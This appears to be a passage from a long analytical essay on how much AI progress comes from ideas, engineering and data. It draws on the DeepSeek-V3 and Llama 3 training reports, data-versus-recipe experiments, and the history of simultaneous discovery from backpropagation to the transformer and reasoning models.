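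Many of the gains carry over to moderately larger models. In January 2025, when the small model trained 15 times as fast as at the start, Jordan applied the same methods to a model with 350 million parameters and cut its training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier version of the code matched GPT-2's performance on a standard test for 40% of the money Karpathy had needed. Still, Jordan and colleagues expect some of the methods, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, to fail in larger models.

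Hans Gundlach compared the speedrun with his own decomposition of algorithmic progress. He and Parker Whitfill separately estimate that the computation needed to train a GPT-2-level model has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. Gundlach's decomposition implies almost the same rate, 1.58 a year, for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The closeness of these rates partly reflects how they were calculated. His speedrun figure spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, although competitors achieved it in under two, and the decomposition's rate includes the switch to the transformer, which came before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the decomposition predicts a 2.9-fold gain, while the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun methods work only at this size and that his decomposition missed some real improvements.

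He also finds no speedrun method whose benefit clearly grows with scale as the transformer's does. Such a method would be hard to detect in a competition that uses a fixed small model, so the competition's ranking of ideas can differ greatly from their value to a company training a frontier model. Record 2, which came partly from Jordan's tuned learning rate, has a larger log share than Muon's first record. But that learning rate suits one small network, and developers have since used Muon to train models thousands of times larger.

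## Engineering, infrastructure and data compared with conceptual ideas

Most of the speedrun's gains came from fairly shallow changes. A company training a frontier model needs much more of this kind of work, on thousands of chips instead of eight, and most of it is never named or published.

The work falls into five rough categories. Systems engineering makes a training run fast and keeps it going. Data work means collecting text, removing duplicates and poor material, and choosing the mixture. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate and model size. Training environments are simulated tasks, such as using a copy of a shopping website, that models train on and software scores. Evaluation means testing models so that developers know which changes to keep.

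### How DeepSeek trained V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's engineering work in unusual detail. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the earlier research and test runs that went into developing the method.

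Developers usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's team did most of the multiplication in 8 bits, which in theory doubles its speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can force the values around it towards zero. The team therefore divided the numbers into small groups, each with its own scaling factor. The chips also added the products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the team regularly moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. The team kept sensitive parts of the network, such as attention, in higher precision. In two trial runs of about a trillion tokens each, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

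The second problem was communication. The experts (the parts of the network that only some tokens use) sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. For V3 this took about as long as the computation. The team wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips compute on one batch while another batch's data is travelling, and reported that nearly all of the communication happened during computation. Compared with doing the two in turn, a complete overlap would double the speed, but each chip used 20 of its 132 processing units to move data, which lowers the maximum speedup to about 1.7 times. DeepSeek did not publish a measured speedup.

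Load balancing keeps some chips from waiting while others handle the most popular experts. The usual method adds a penalty to the loss, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek's team instead made overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens after each training step. In a test with a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2. The team reported no saving in computation. In a smaller experiment, a penalty applied to a whole batch of text worked as well as the new method (both reached a loss of 2.253), while a penalty applied to each sequence gave 2.258. The benefit seems to come more from looser balancing than from the new mechanism.

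Solutions like these can quickly become outdated. DualPipe fed data in from both ends of the network, which required two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites later work showing that this was unnecessary. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company merged communication and computation into a single program on the chip. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that, on newer chips, overlapping communication and computation can slow the computation by more time than the overlap saves.

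Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. Meta used nearly 12 times as much, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, yet V3's base model did better on most of DeepSeek's own tests. V3's training achieved about 340 trillion useful operations per chip per second, fewer than the 380 to 430 trillion for Llama 3. But V3 needed fewer operations in total, mainly because it used 37 billion parameters for each token instead of 405 billion. DeepSeek's engineering kept communication between chips from cancelling that advantage.

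Data probably mattered as well. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, and V3 scored 61.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 49.0 for Llama 3. Llama 3 was slightly better at predicting general text.

### Keeping a large run alive

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run, on up to 16,384 chips, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions (35%, though the paper prints 30.1%), the chips' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. When one chip fails in a run like this, all the others have to stop and restart from the last saved copy. Automated recovery still kept the run making progress more than 90% of the time.

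Some faults corrupt the model without stopping the run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips. Numerical errors interrupted the run 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

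At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery, which would leave 44% of the time for training. They redesigned the system so that only the group of chips containing the fault has to restart. This cut the lost time to three minutes per failure and raised productive time to 80%, 1.8 times as much as before. The gain is about as large as that from the best single refinement in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. It also depends on scale, since the older method loses only 3–5% of the time on 32,000 chips.

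The 44% figure may be too low, however. If each server holds eight chips, as in the Llama 3 cluster, the failure rate of the 32,000-chip run implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips. The old method would then be productive 80% of the time, and the redesign would improve on it by a factor of only about 1.2.

Engineers also interrupt training on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions in three months across the company's language-model training, mostly to make the code faster or test new settings. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports about 44,000 failures over the same period.

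### How much systems work has added

In February 2026 the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to separate systems work from other kinds of progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His first version allowed for a gain of up to about 20 from what he calls optimisations, such as lower precision and better use of many chips at once. A commenter objected that large training runs had hardly become more efficient in their use of hardware. The commenter's figures give the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that went into useful calculation:

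| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. The commenter concluded that systems work had contributed a factor of about 2, not 20.

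Byrnes accepted the figures but not the conclusion. In his revised version, he suggests a 20-fold gain over an early, careless implementation, and about a threefold gain over one that engineers have already worked on for some months. He holds the hardware and the model fixed and asks how much more efficiently the model could run with better software, whereas the commenter compares well-engineered runs from different years, on different chips and cluster sizes.

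Suppose a company gets 60% utilisation from its chips, then buys more, and utilisation falls to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The commenter's method shows no progress, while Byrnes's shows a 1.5-fold gain. Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

His comparison is the better guide to what the engineers contributed, because without them utilisation would have stayed at 40%. But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run that starts at 30% can improve by a factor of at most 3.3, and such gains can't keep multiplying year after year. Anyone who has already counted the additional chips as growth in computation would count the factor of 1.5 twice if they also added it to algorithmic progress.

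Utilisation is also a narrow measure, because it usually leaves out time lost to failures. Still, the similar results at Google, Meta and ByteDance suggest that several companies have people who can do this work. Companies with poor results would have been less likely to publish them, so the published results are only weak evidence that such people are replaceable.

### How much comes from data

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argues that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. At his estimated rate of progress, the computation needed for a given capability should have fallen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that.

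Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, shows how much training data can matter. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, though it needed an already trained BERT to learn from. Ho is not fully convinced that distillation explains the fast pace of progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

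He draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), in which the researcher Beren Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Companies also pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. Millidge had no experiment to support his view, so he proposed testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new data.

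Patel and Han ran an experiment much like this for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the creators of the 2025 collection trained a program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

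Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each collection explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But independent gains of 12.0 times and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Data's share of the log gain therefore depends on which change comes first. It is 92% if the data improves first and 52% if the recipe does, and the recipe accounts for the rest.

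The choice of tests matters too. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because such material helps little with simple questions in English. Patel and Han also warn that larger models may be less sensitive to poor data. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers train much larger models without the runs failing, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

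These results are consistent with the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues, who measured loss on a fixed kind of text. Carefully chosen data can greatly improve test scores while hardly changing that loss, so the part of the efficiency gain they could not explain is a poor guide to data's contribution to useful skills.

Byrnes also gives data the largest share in his rough account of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 8 for data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods and 2.5 for optimisations. These factors are guesses that he chose to multiply to 600.

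### Whether execution is scarcer than ideas

Evidence like this can suggest that ideas are plentiful but few people can carry them out. DeepSeek's work on V3 partly supports that view. Other researchers had already published mixture-of-experts designs and methods for low-precision training, but DeepSeek's team says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works in an extremely large model. Data work may not need much insight. Patel and Han report a comment by the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements look like something automated researchers could find by trying different datasets.

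The reply is that execution is expensive, so the choice of what to execute matters a great deal. Tao and colleagues worked on several ways to speed up training that they did not adopt, including two methods of overlapping communication with computation. Choosing the wrong model size can waste more. Small errors do little harm, since Meta's team, which trained many small models to choose the size of Llama 3, found that the loss changes very little near the best size. But a developer who carefully followed Kaplan's rule in a large run would, by Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, have wasted most of the computation, and skilled engineering would not have made up for this.

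Whether ideas or engineering is scarcer probably depends on what it takes to test an idea. In the speedrun, where an attempt costs very little, one contributor said that ideas were the bottleneck. When a test requires thousands of chips and months of new software, many plausible ideas have to wait. The two also overlap in practice, since giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor was engineering work but also an idea.

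### Why complementary inputs have no separate shares

Progress doesn't divide cleanly into a percentage from ideas and a percentage from engineering. Tao and colleagues write the number of chip-hours a training run needs as F/R, where F is the number of useful operations and R is how many of them a chip completes in an hour. If new ideas only lowered F and engineering only raised R, each one's share of the credit would be its share of the fall in log chip-hours, but an idea that lowers F can also lower R.

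In their hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts model needs half as many operations as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. On infrastructure poorly suited to it, it trains only 1.08 times as fast as the ordinary model, because the chips spend so much time moving data. On infrastructure designed for it, it trains 1.67 times as fast. The next table adds the assumption that the new infrastructure does not speed up the ordinary model.

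| | Old infrastructure | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1× | 1× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.08× | 1.67× |

If the idea comes first, it raises the speed from 1 to 1.08 and the engineering provides the rest of the gain, which gives the idea a log share of 15%. If the engineering comes first, it adds no speed until the idea is added, so the idea gets 100%. Averaging the two orders gives the idea 58% and the engineering 42%. This is a reasonable way to split a prize, but it does not describe what would have happened without one or the other. The whole gain disappears without the idea, and 85% of it, measured in logs, disappears without the engineering. These contributions add up to 185%, so they cannot be shares of a total.

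A commenter on Byrnes's post makes a similar point about reasoning models. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on problems whose answers software can check. The problems would have been useless for this before someone invented the method, and the method needs problems to work on.

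## The historical record of simultaneous discovery

If the people who invented the method for training reasoning models had not done so, somebody else probably would have later. An inventor's counterfactual contribution depends largely on how long that delay would have been. Nobody can observe the delay directly, but one clue is that people have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Sociologists call this multiple discovery.

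### The lists and what they leave out

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) summarised the usual inference that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem.

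According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton regarded even discoveries with only one discoverer as multiples in which the first discoverer had forestalled the others. Scientists worry a lot about being beaten to a result, which would make little sense if nobody else were close to it.

The 1922 list is vague about what makes two discoveries the same. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics harshly criticized it for this. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because Harvey's contribution differed so much from Cesalpino's, yet they kept the inverse-square law of gravity while admitting that Halley may have contributed less than Newton. They also counted Mendel's 1865 work on heredity and its rediscovery by three botanists in 1900 as the same discovery. That case supports both sides, since three people found the same thing in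 one year, but hardly anyone had noticed Mendel's work in the 35 years before.

A list of multiples also leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made, so it can't show how common multiples are. Suppose the number of people who independently make each possible discovery averages one and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, unrelated events. Then 26% of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, enough to fill a very long list, but 37% would have only one and another 37% would have none.

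In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples. They counted papers as the same discovery if each had independently displaced the same earlier reference, as measured by the disruption index. They agree with Merton that discoveries depend more on historical context than on individual genius, but they find a long-tailed distribution instead of the Poisson one he assumed. This suggests that some discoveries have many potential discoverers and others very few. Their definition of a shared discovery is loose, however, because two papers can replace the same older work with quite different ideas.

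Merton thought discoveries were inevitable only under conditions nobody had yet identified, because historians know who succeeded but rarely know how many others tried and failed. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. Cutting the number to one team to avoid duplication lowers that chance to 30%. The discovery was likely only because all five teams were working on it, even though the other four may look superfluous after one succeeds.

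### How often scientists duplicate each other

The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a whole field instead of a list of famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were halfway done on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, and found 10,927. This method can only detect pairs with enough citations, so the low rate is weak evidence that simultaneous discovery is rare.

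The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database before publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this database to identify cases where two teams had independently worked on closely related proteins. Clancy reports that this happened for 2.9% of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) found that the second team received 21% fewer citations. An earlier draft estimated that coming second reduced a team's chance of publishing by only 2.6%. The public record in this field therefore shows most of the finished duplicates, but not the projects that people abandoned after hearing about a rival.

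Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it might take for someone else to publish an idea. If a project takes a year and has a 2–3% risk of duplication, and the risk stays the same every year, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea with a 10% risk each year, the chance falls to 12%.

There is good evidence that important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and proteins that looked valuable in advance drew more teams. Clancy concludes that the main ideas in science are robust but the smaller ones that branch off from them are not. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people are looking for them.

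*How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, by the technology writer Brian Potter, gives much higher rates for famous inventions. He examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, several people had made serious attempts or described a workable version, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Potter tried to exclude cases of copying, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which he developed in England only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But the list includes only inventions that became famous, and historians search most thoroughly for rivals to those.

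In a later analysis, which (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter used an AI model to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became feasible. By the model's estimates, 75% of those made after 1900 appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward. These dates are guesses made with hindsight, which can make an invention look easier than it was. Even so, for an important idea in a crowded field, a delay of a few years seems a more reasonable starting assumption than a delay of decades.

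### Neural networks before the transformer

Researchers have argued about credit in most of the best-documented AI cases, so these cases don't show how common multiple discovery is in the field. But their dates and details show how much a "duplicate" can differ from the version that became famous.

Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter in a network contributed to its error, working backwards from the output. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation in his master's thesis in Helsinki, as a way to trace rounding errors through a computation. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and published its application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions in 1985. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular and showed that networks trained this way learned useful internal representations.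 The mathematics had been available 16 years earlier, but Linnainmaa had no neural network to apply it to, and for much of that time few people worked on networks with several layers. Once interest revived, three groups published within about a year, which suggests that no single group was essential by then.

The gap was shorter for image recognition on graphics chips. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft ran convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns across a whole image, on such chips and made them up to about four times as fast. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used a faster version to win a contest for recognising traffic signs. AlexNet followed in 2012 with the same basic network design, also on graphics chips, but it learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million images, compared with 43 categories from about 39,000 images for Cireşan's system.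 It also used a simpler activation function and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. AlexNet's error rate in the ImageNet contest was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The AlexNet paper cited Cireşan's work, so the two were not fully independent, but without AlexNet someone else would probably have achieved a strong result on ordinary photographs a year or two later.

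Highway networks and residual networks are closer to being the same idea. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a layer that mixes its input x with a transformed version H(x):

output = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

Here T(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 whose value the network learns. When the gate is near 0, the signal passes through unchanged, which makes very deep networks trainable. Seven months later, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, in which

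output = F(x) + x

Highway networks and residual networks both have a path that carries the input past each layer. In highway networks, a gate controls how much of the input gets through. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft left out the gate in their residual networks, so the path is always fully open, and used 152 layers to win the 2015 ImageNet contest. They described highway networks as concurrent work. Without the Microsoft team, somebody would still have had to find that the simpler version works better at great depth, but this was a small step from the published paper on highway networks.

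### The precursors of the transformer

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in September 2014. For each word it produced, their network calculated which words of the original sentence were most relevant, but it still processed the sentence with a recurrent network. In January 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata applied attention within a single text, a technique now called self-attention, but they also kept the recurrent network.

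Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google removed recurrence in June 2016. Their model compared two sentences using attention and small feedforward networks, and could also relate the words within each sentence to one another. It ignored most information about word order and could not generate text. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four authors, later co-wrote the transformer paper, so this work is partly an earlier stage of the same project rather than evidence that another group was about to succeed.

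The transformer's closest outside rival was a translation system that Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published in May 2017. It replaced recurrence with convolutions and used attention in every layer of the part that writes the translation. Like the transformer, it could process all the words of a training sentence at once. The transformer paper, which appeared a month later, instead made self-attention the only way for words to exchange information, with several attention "heads" working in parallel inside a deep stack of layers with residual connections.

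On English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 on a standard measure, against 25.2 for Facebook's single model, and needed about a third of the computation to train. That saving is much smaller than the transformer's estimated gain over an LSTM at larger scales. The comparison with Facebook's model comes closer to showing what difference the transformer made, because that model existed whether or not Google's team succeeded. But a comparison at one small scale cannot show whether the advantage would have grown in larger models.

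Nobody else is known to have been working on a complete equivalent of the transformer in June 2017. All its components were public, though, and at least two large companies were trying to remove recurrence from translation. It therefore seems plausible that without "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer would have arrived one to two years later, though the delay could have been five years if researchers had become attached to convolutions.

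Schmidhuber has argued for a much earlier origin. In 1991 he proposed a network that programs a second network by changing its "fast weights", which are parameters that change while the network reads its input. For each input, the first network produces two lists of numbers, now called a key k and a value v. It multiplies every number in one by every number in the other and adds the resulting grid to a matrix W. To retrieve information, the second network multiplies W by a query q:

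Wq = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

The right-hand side is a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is attention in its simplest, linear form, and in 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed the equivalence in detail. The 2017 transformer passes the matches through an exponential function and scales them to add up to one. That lets it put most of the weight on a few words, but the sum can no longer be stored in one matrix of fixed size. The 1991 proposal also lacked multiple heads, deep stacks of layers and any demonstration on a large body of text.

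The mathematical claim is sound, but saying that the transformer existed 26 years early would be misleading. Few people saw the connection until researchers had simplified the transformer's attention into the linear form. If anything, the case shows how long a good idea can go unused when chips and data are too limited to show its value.

### Scaling laws and reasoning models

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size, data or computation. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power of the amount of training data. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one formula to both model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues' paper of January 2020 added training computation and the rule that Chinchilla's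 developers later corrected. The regularity itself would have become known without that paper.

Reasoning models look like the clearest recent case of multiple discovery, but also the hardest to interpret. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that performance kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the method. In January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 within days of each other. Both teams rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. Neither searched over possible lines of reasoning or used a second model to grade each step, though many researchers had expected to need these more complicated methods. The teams used different training algorithms, and DeepSeek also showed that reasoning could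 emerge without any worked examples to start from.

The two companies' papers are good evidence that they worked on the method independently, since neither had time to copy the other, but poor evidence that either would have produced a reasoning model by January 2025 without o1. Every competitor learned from OpenAI's demonstration that the approach worked, that long chains of reasoning were worth the extra computation, and roughly how performance would grow. This information was valuable even without the details of the method, because researchers often spend most of their time on approaches that fail. The four-month gap therefore shows how fast capable companies can follow a public demonstration, not how long they would have taken to make the discovery.

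However, DeepSeek had started earlier. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a language model for mathematics trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Without OpenAI, the delay might have been about a year instead of four months, though that is a guess.

The same distinction applies to older cases. The 1985 versions of backpropagation preceded the famous demonstration, and He and colleagues called highway networks concurrent work, so both are closer to independent discovery. The many image-recognition networks that appeared in 2013 followed AlexNet's victory, so they are little evidence of what would have happened without it.

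### What a discoverer adds

Suppose an idea is worth $100 million a year for 20 years, or $2 billion in total. If someone else would have found it six months later, the discoverer's counterfactual contribution is $50 million. A two-year delay would make it $200 million, and a five-year delay $500 million.

This assumes the same benefit every year, but the benefit of a successful AI idea usually grows. The next table also includes two cases in which the benefit starts at zero and rises by an equal amount each year. In the first, it grows for reasons unrelated to the idea, such as cheaper chips, so a late discovery loses only the early, less valuable years. In the second, it grows because people build on the idea, so a late discovery also delays all their later work.

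| Delay avoided | Constant benefit | Growing benefit, for outside reasons | Growing benefit, through later work on the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5% | 0.06% | 5% |
| 2 years | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 5 years | 25% | 6% | 44% |

The percentages are shares of the idea's total benefit over the 20 years. With a two-year delay, the discoverer's share differs by a factor of 19 depending on why the benefit grew. The transformer fits both explanations. Its advantage increased as companies bought more chips, which they might have done anyway. Engineers also spent years building software and methods around it.

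The size of an improvement differs from how long the field would have waited for somebody else to find it. MIT CSAIL describes the transformer's efficiency gain as equal to almost two years of algorithmic progress. On that estimate, a field that never found the transformer would stay almost two years behind. If somebody else had found it after one year, the field would have been behind for only that year, apart from any delay to later work that built on it.

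Averages can also mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody else finds an idea in six months and a 10% chance that it takes ten years. The expected delay is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 years, and more than two thirds of it comes from the unlikely ten-year case. So most discoverers could be nearly replaceable while a few made a very large difference, without anyone knowing which ones.

Merton's theory of genius was that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many scientists to make them all. Someone who has ten equally valuable ideas, each six months early, contributes as much as someone who has one such idea five years early. Yet in a record of multiple discovery, the first person would look replaceable every time. Judging such a researcher's contribution requires adding up, over a whole career, how much later each discovery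 would have come without them.

The calculation also depends on what counts as finding an idea. Merton pointed out that a discovery can be published and go unnoticed, so a second discoverer may bring it into use. Linnainmaa's thesis did little for neural networks until others applied the same method to them. In such cases, the person who gives a convincing demonstration may contribute more than the person who had the idea first, even though the latter would win a priority dispute.

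### The case against inevitability

Wars have sometimes separated groups of capable scientists, creating something close to an experiment. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had already worked extensively on such problems. If any capable group would have made the same discoveries at about the same time, the two sides' work should have overlapped more.

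AI researchers have also neglected ideas that were available to them. In the 1970s, many believed that multilayer networks were a dead end, partly because of a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple ones. As a result, fewer people worked on problems where they might have rediscovered backpropagation. The mistake in Kaplan's rule lasted for two years, although several companies had the money and a strong reason to check it. Widely shared wrong beliefs weaken the argument that in a large field someone else would soon have made the same discovery, since a thousand researchers who all avoid the same approach provide very little redundancy.

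Early choices can also change which discoveries come next. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that ideas often win because they suit the chips and software available at the time. The transformer suited graphics chips very well. Once it succeeded, companies designed later chips and software for it, which made alternatives harder to test fairly. Without the 2017 paper, the field might have spent several years improving Facebook's convolutions or a faster recurrent network and ended up with a different standard design, which might have been better or worse than the transformer. The delay calculation does not cover this possibility, because it assumes the same idea arrives later.

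These arguments are strongest for periods when few people worked on neural networks. Today many more researchers read the same papers and have access to suitable chips, so several of them could probably discover an improvement that shows up in a cheap experiment. Far fewer could discover an idea that looks useless until someone spends millions of dollars testing it, and companies that keep their failures secret may all give up on it for the same reason.

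## Where widely used techniques came from

If testing an important idea takes thousands of chips, most of the ideas in today's models should have come from the few companies that own that many. We can check this by tracing the parts of a recent model to the people who first described them. DeepSeek's V4 is a good choice because *DeepSeek-V4* describes its design in detail.

### The parts of DeepSeek-V4

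The computation figures in the table come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which added up the computation used in the experiments in each technique's original paper. The last column is a rough estimate of how long it took before at least two developers used the technique in leading models.

| Component | Technique | Year | Authors | Where they worked | FLOP | Years to wide adoption |
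|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Transformer | 2017 | 8 | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| Sharing of keys and values | Multi-query attention | 2019 | 1 | Google | Unknown | 3–4 |
| Position encoding | Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 6 | Zhuiyi Technology | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm | 2019 | 2 | University of Edinburgh | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | 2020 | 1 | Google | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
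| Mixture of experts | Original sparse version | 2017 | 7 | Google | Unknown | 7 |
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeekMoE, with many small experts | 2024 | 17 | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Optimiser, most parameters | Muon | 2024 | 7 | Independent, MIT and others | Unknown | Under 1 |
| Optimiser, the rest | AdamW | 2017 | 2 | University of Freiburg | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| Attention kernel | FlashAttention | 2022 | 5 | Stanford, Buffalo | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
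| Reinforcement training | GRPO | 2024 | 11 | DeepSeek and universities | Unknown | 1 |

A kernel is a program that runs one operation on a chip. DeepSeek writes its own attention kernels but credits FlashAttention as an inspiration.

Rotary embeddings, RMSNorm, Muon, AdamW and FlashAttention, five of the eleven techniques, came from outside the large AI companies. Another four came from Google, and Noam Shazeer worked on all four, writing two of the papers alone. His work is the clearest sign in the table that one person can keep having useful ideas. But the techniques differ greatly in value. SwiGLU gave only a 1.17-fold improvement in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, and multi-query attention mainly saves memory when people use the finished model.

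The table would be somewhat different for another model. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares five open models and finds that the only component they all share is SiLU, the function SwiGLU is based on. But the differences are often small. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 differ in how they balance and share experts but follow the same main design.

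### Rotary position embeddings

Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so earlier models added a separate position signal to each word. In early 2021 Jianlin Su, who worked at Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, described another approach on his Chinese-language blog. He and five colleagues published a paper on it that April.

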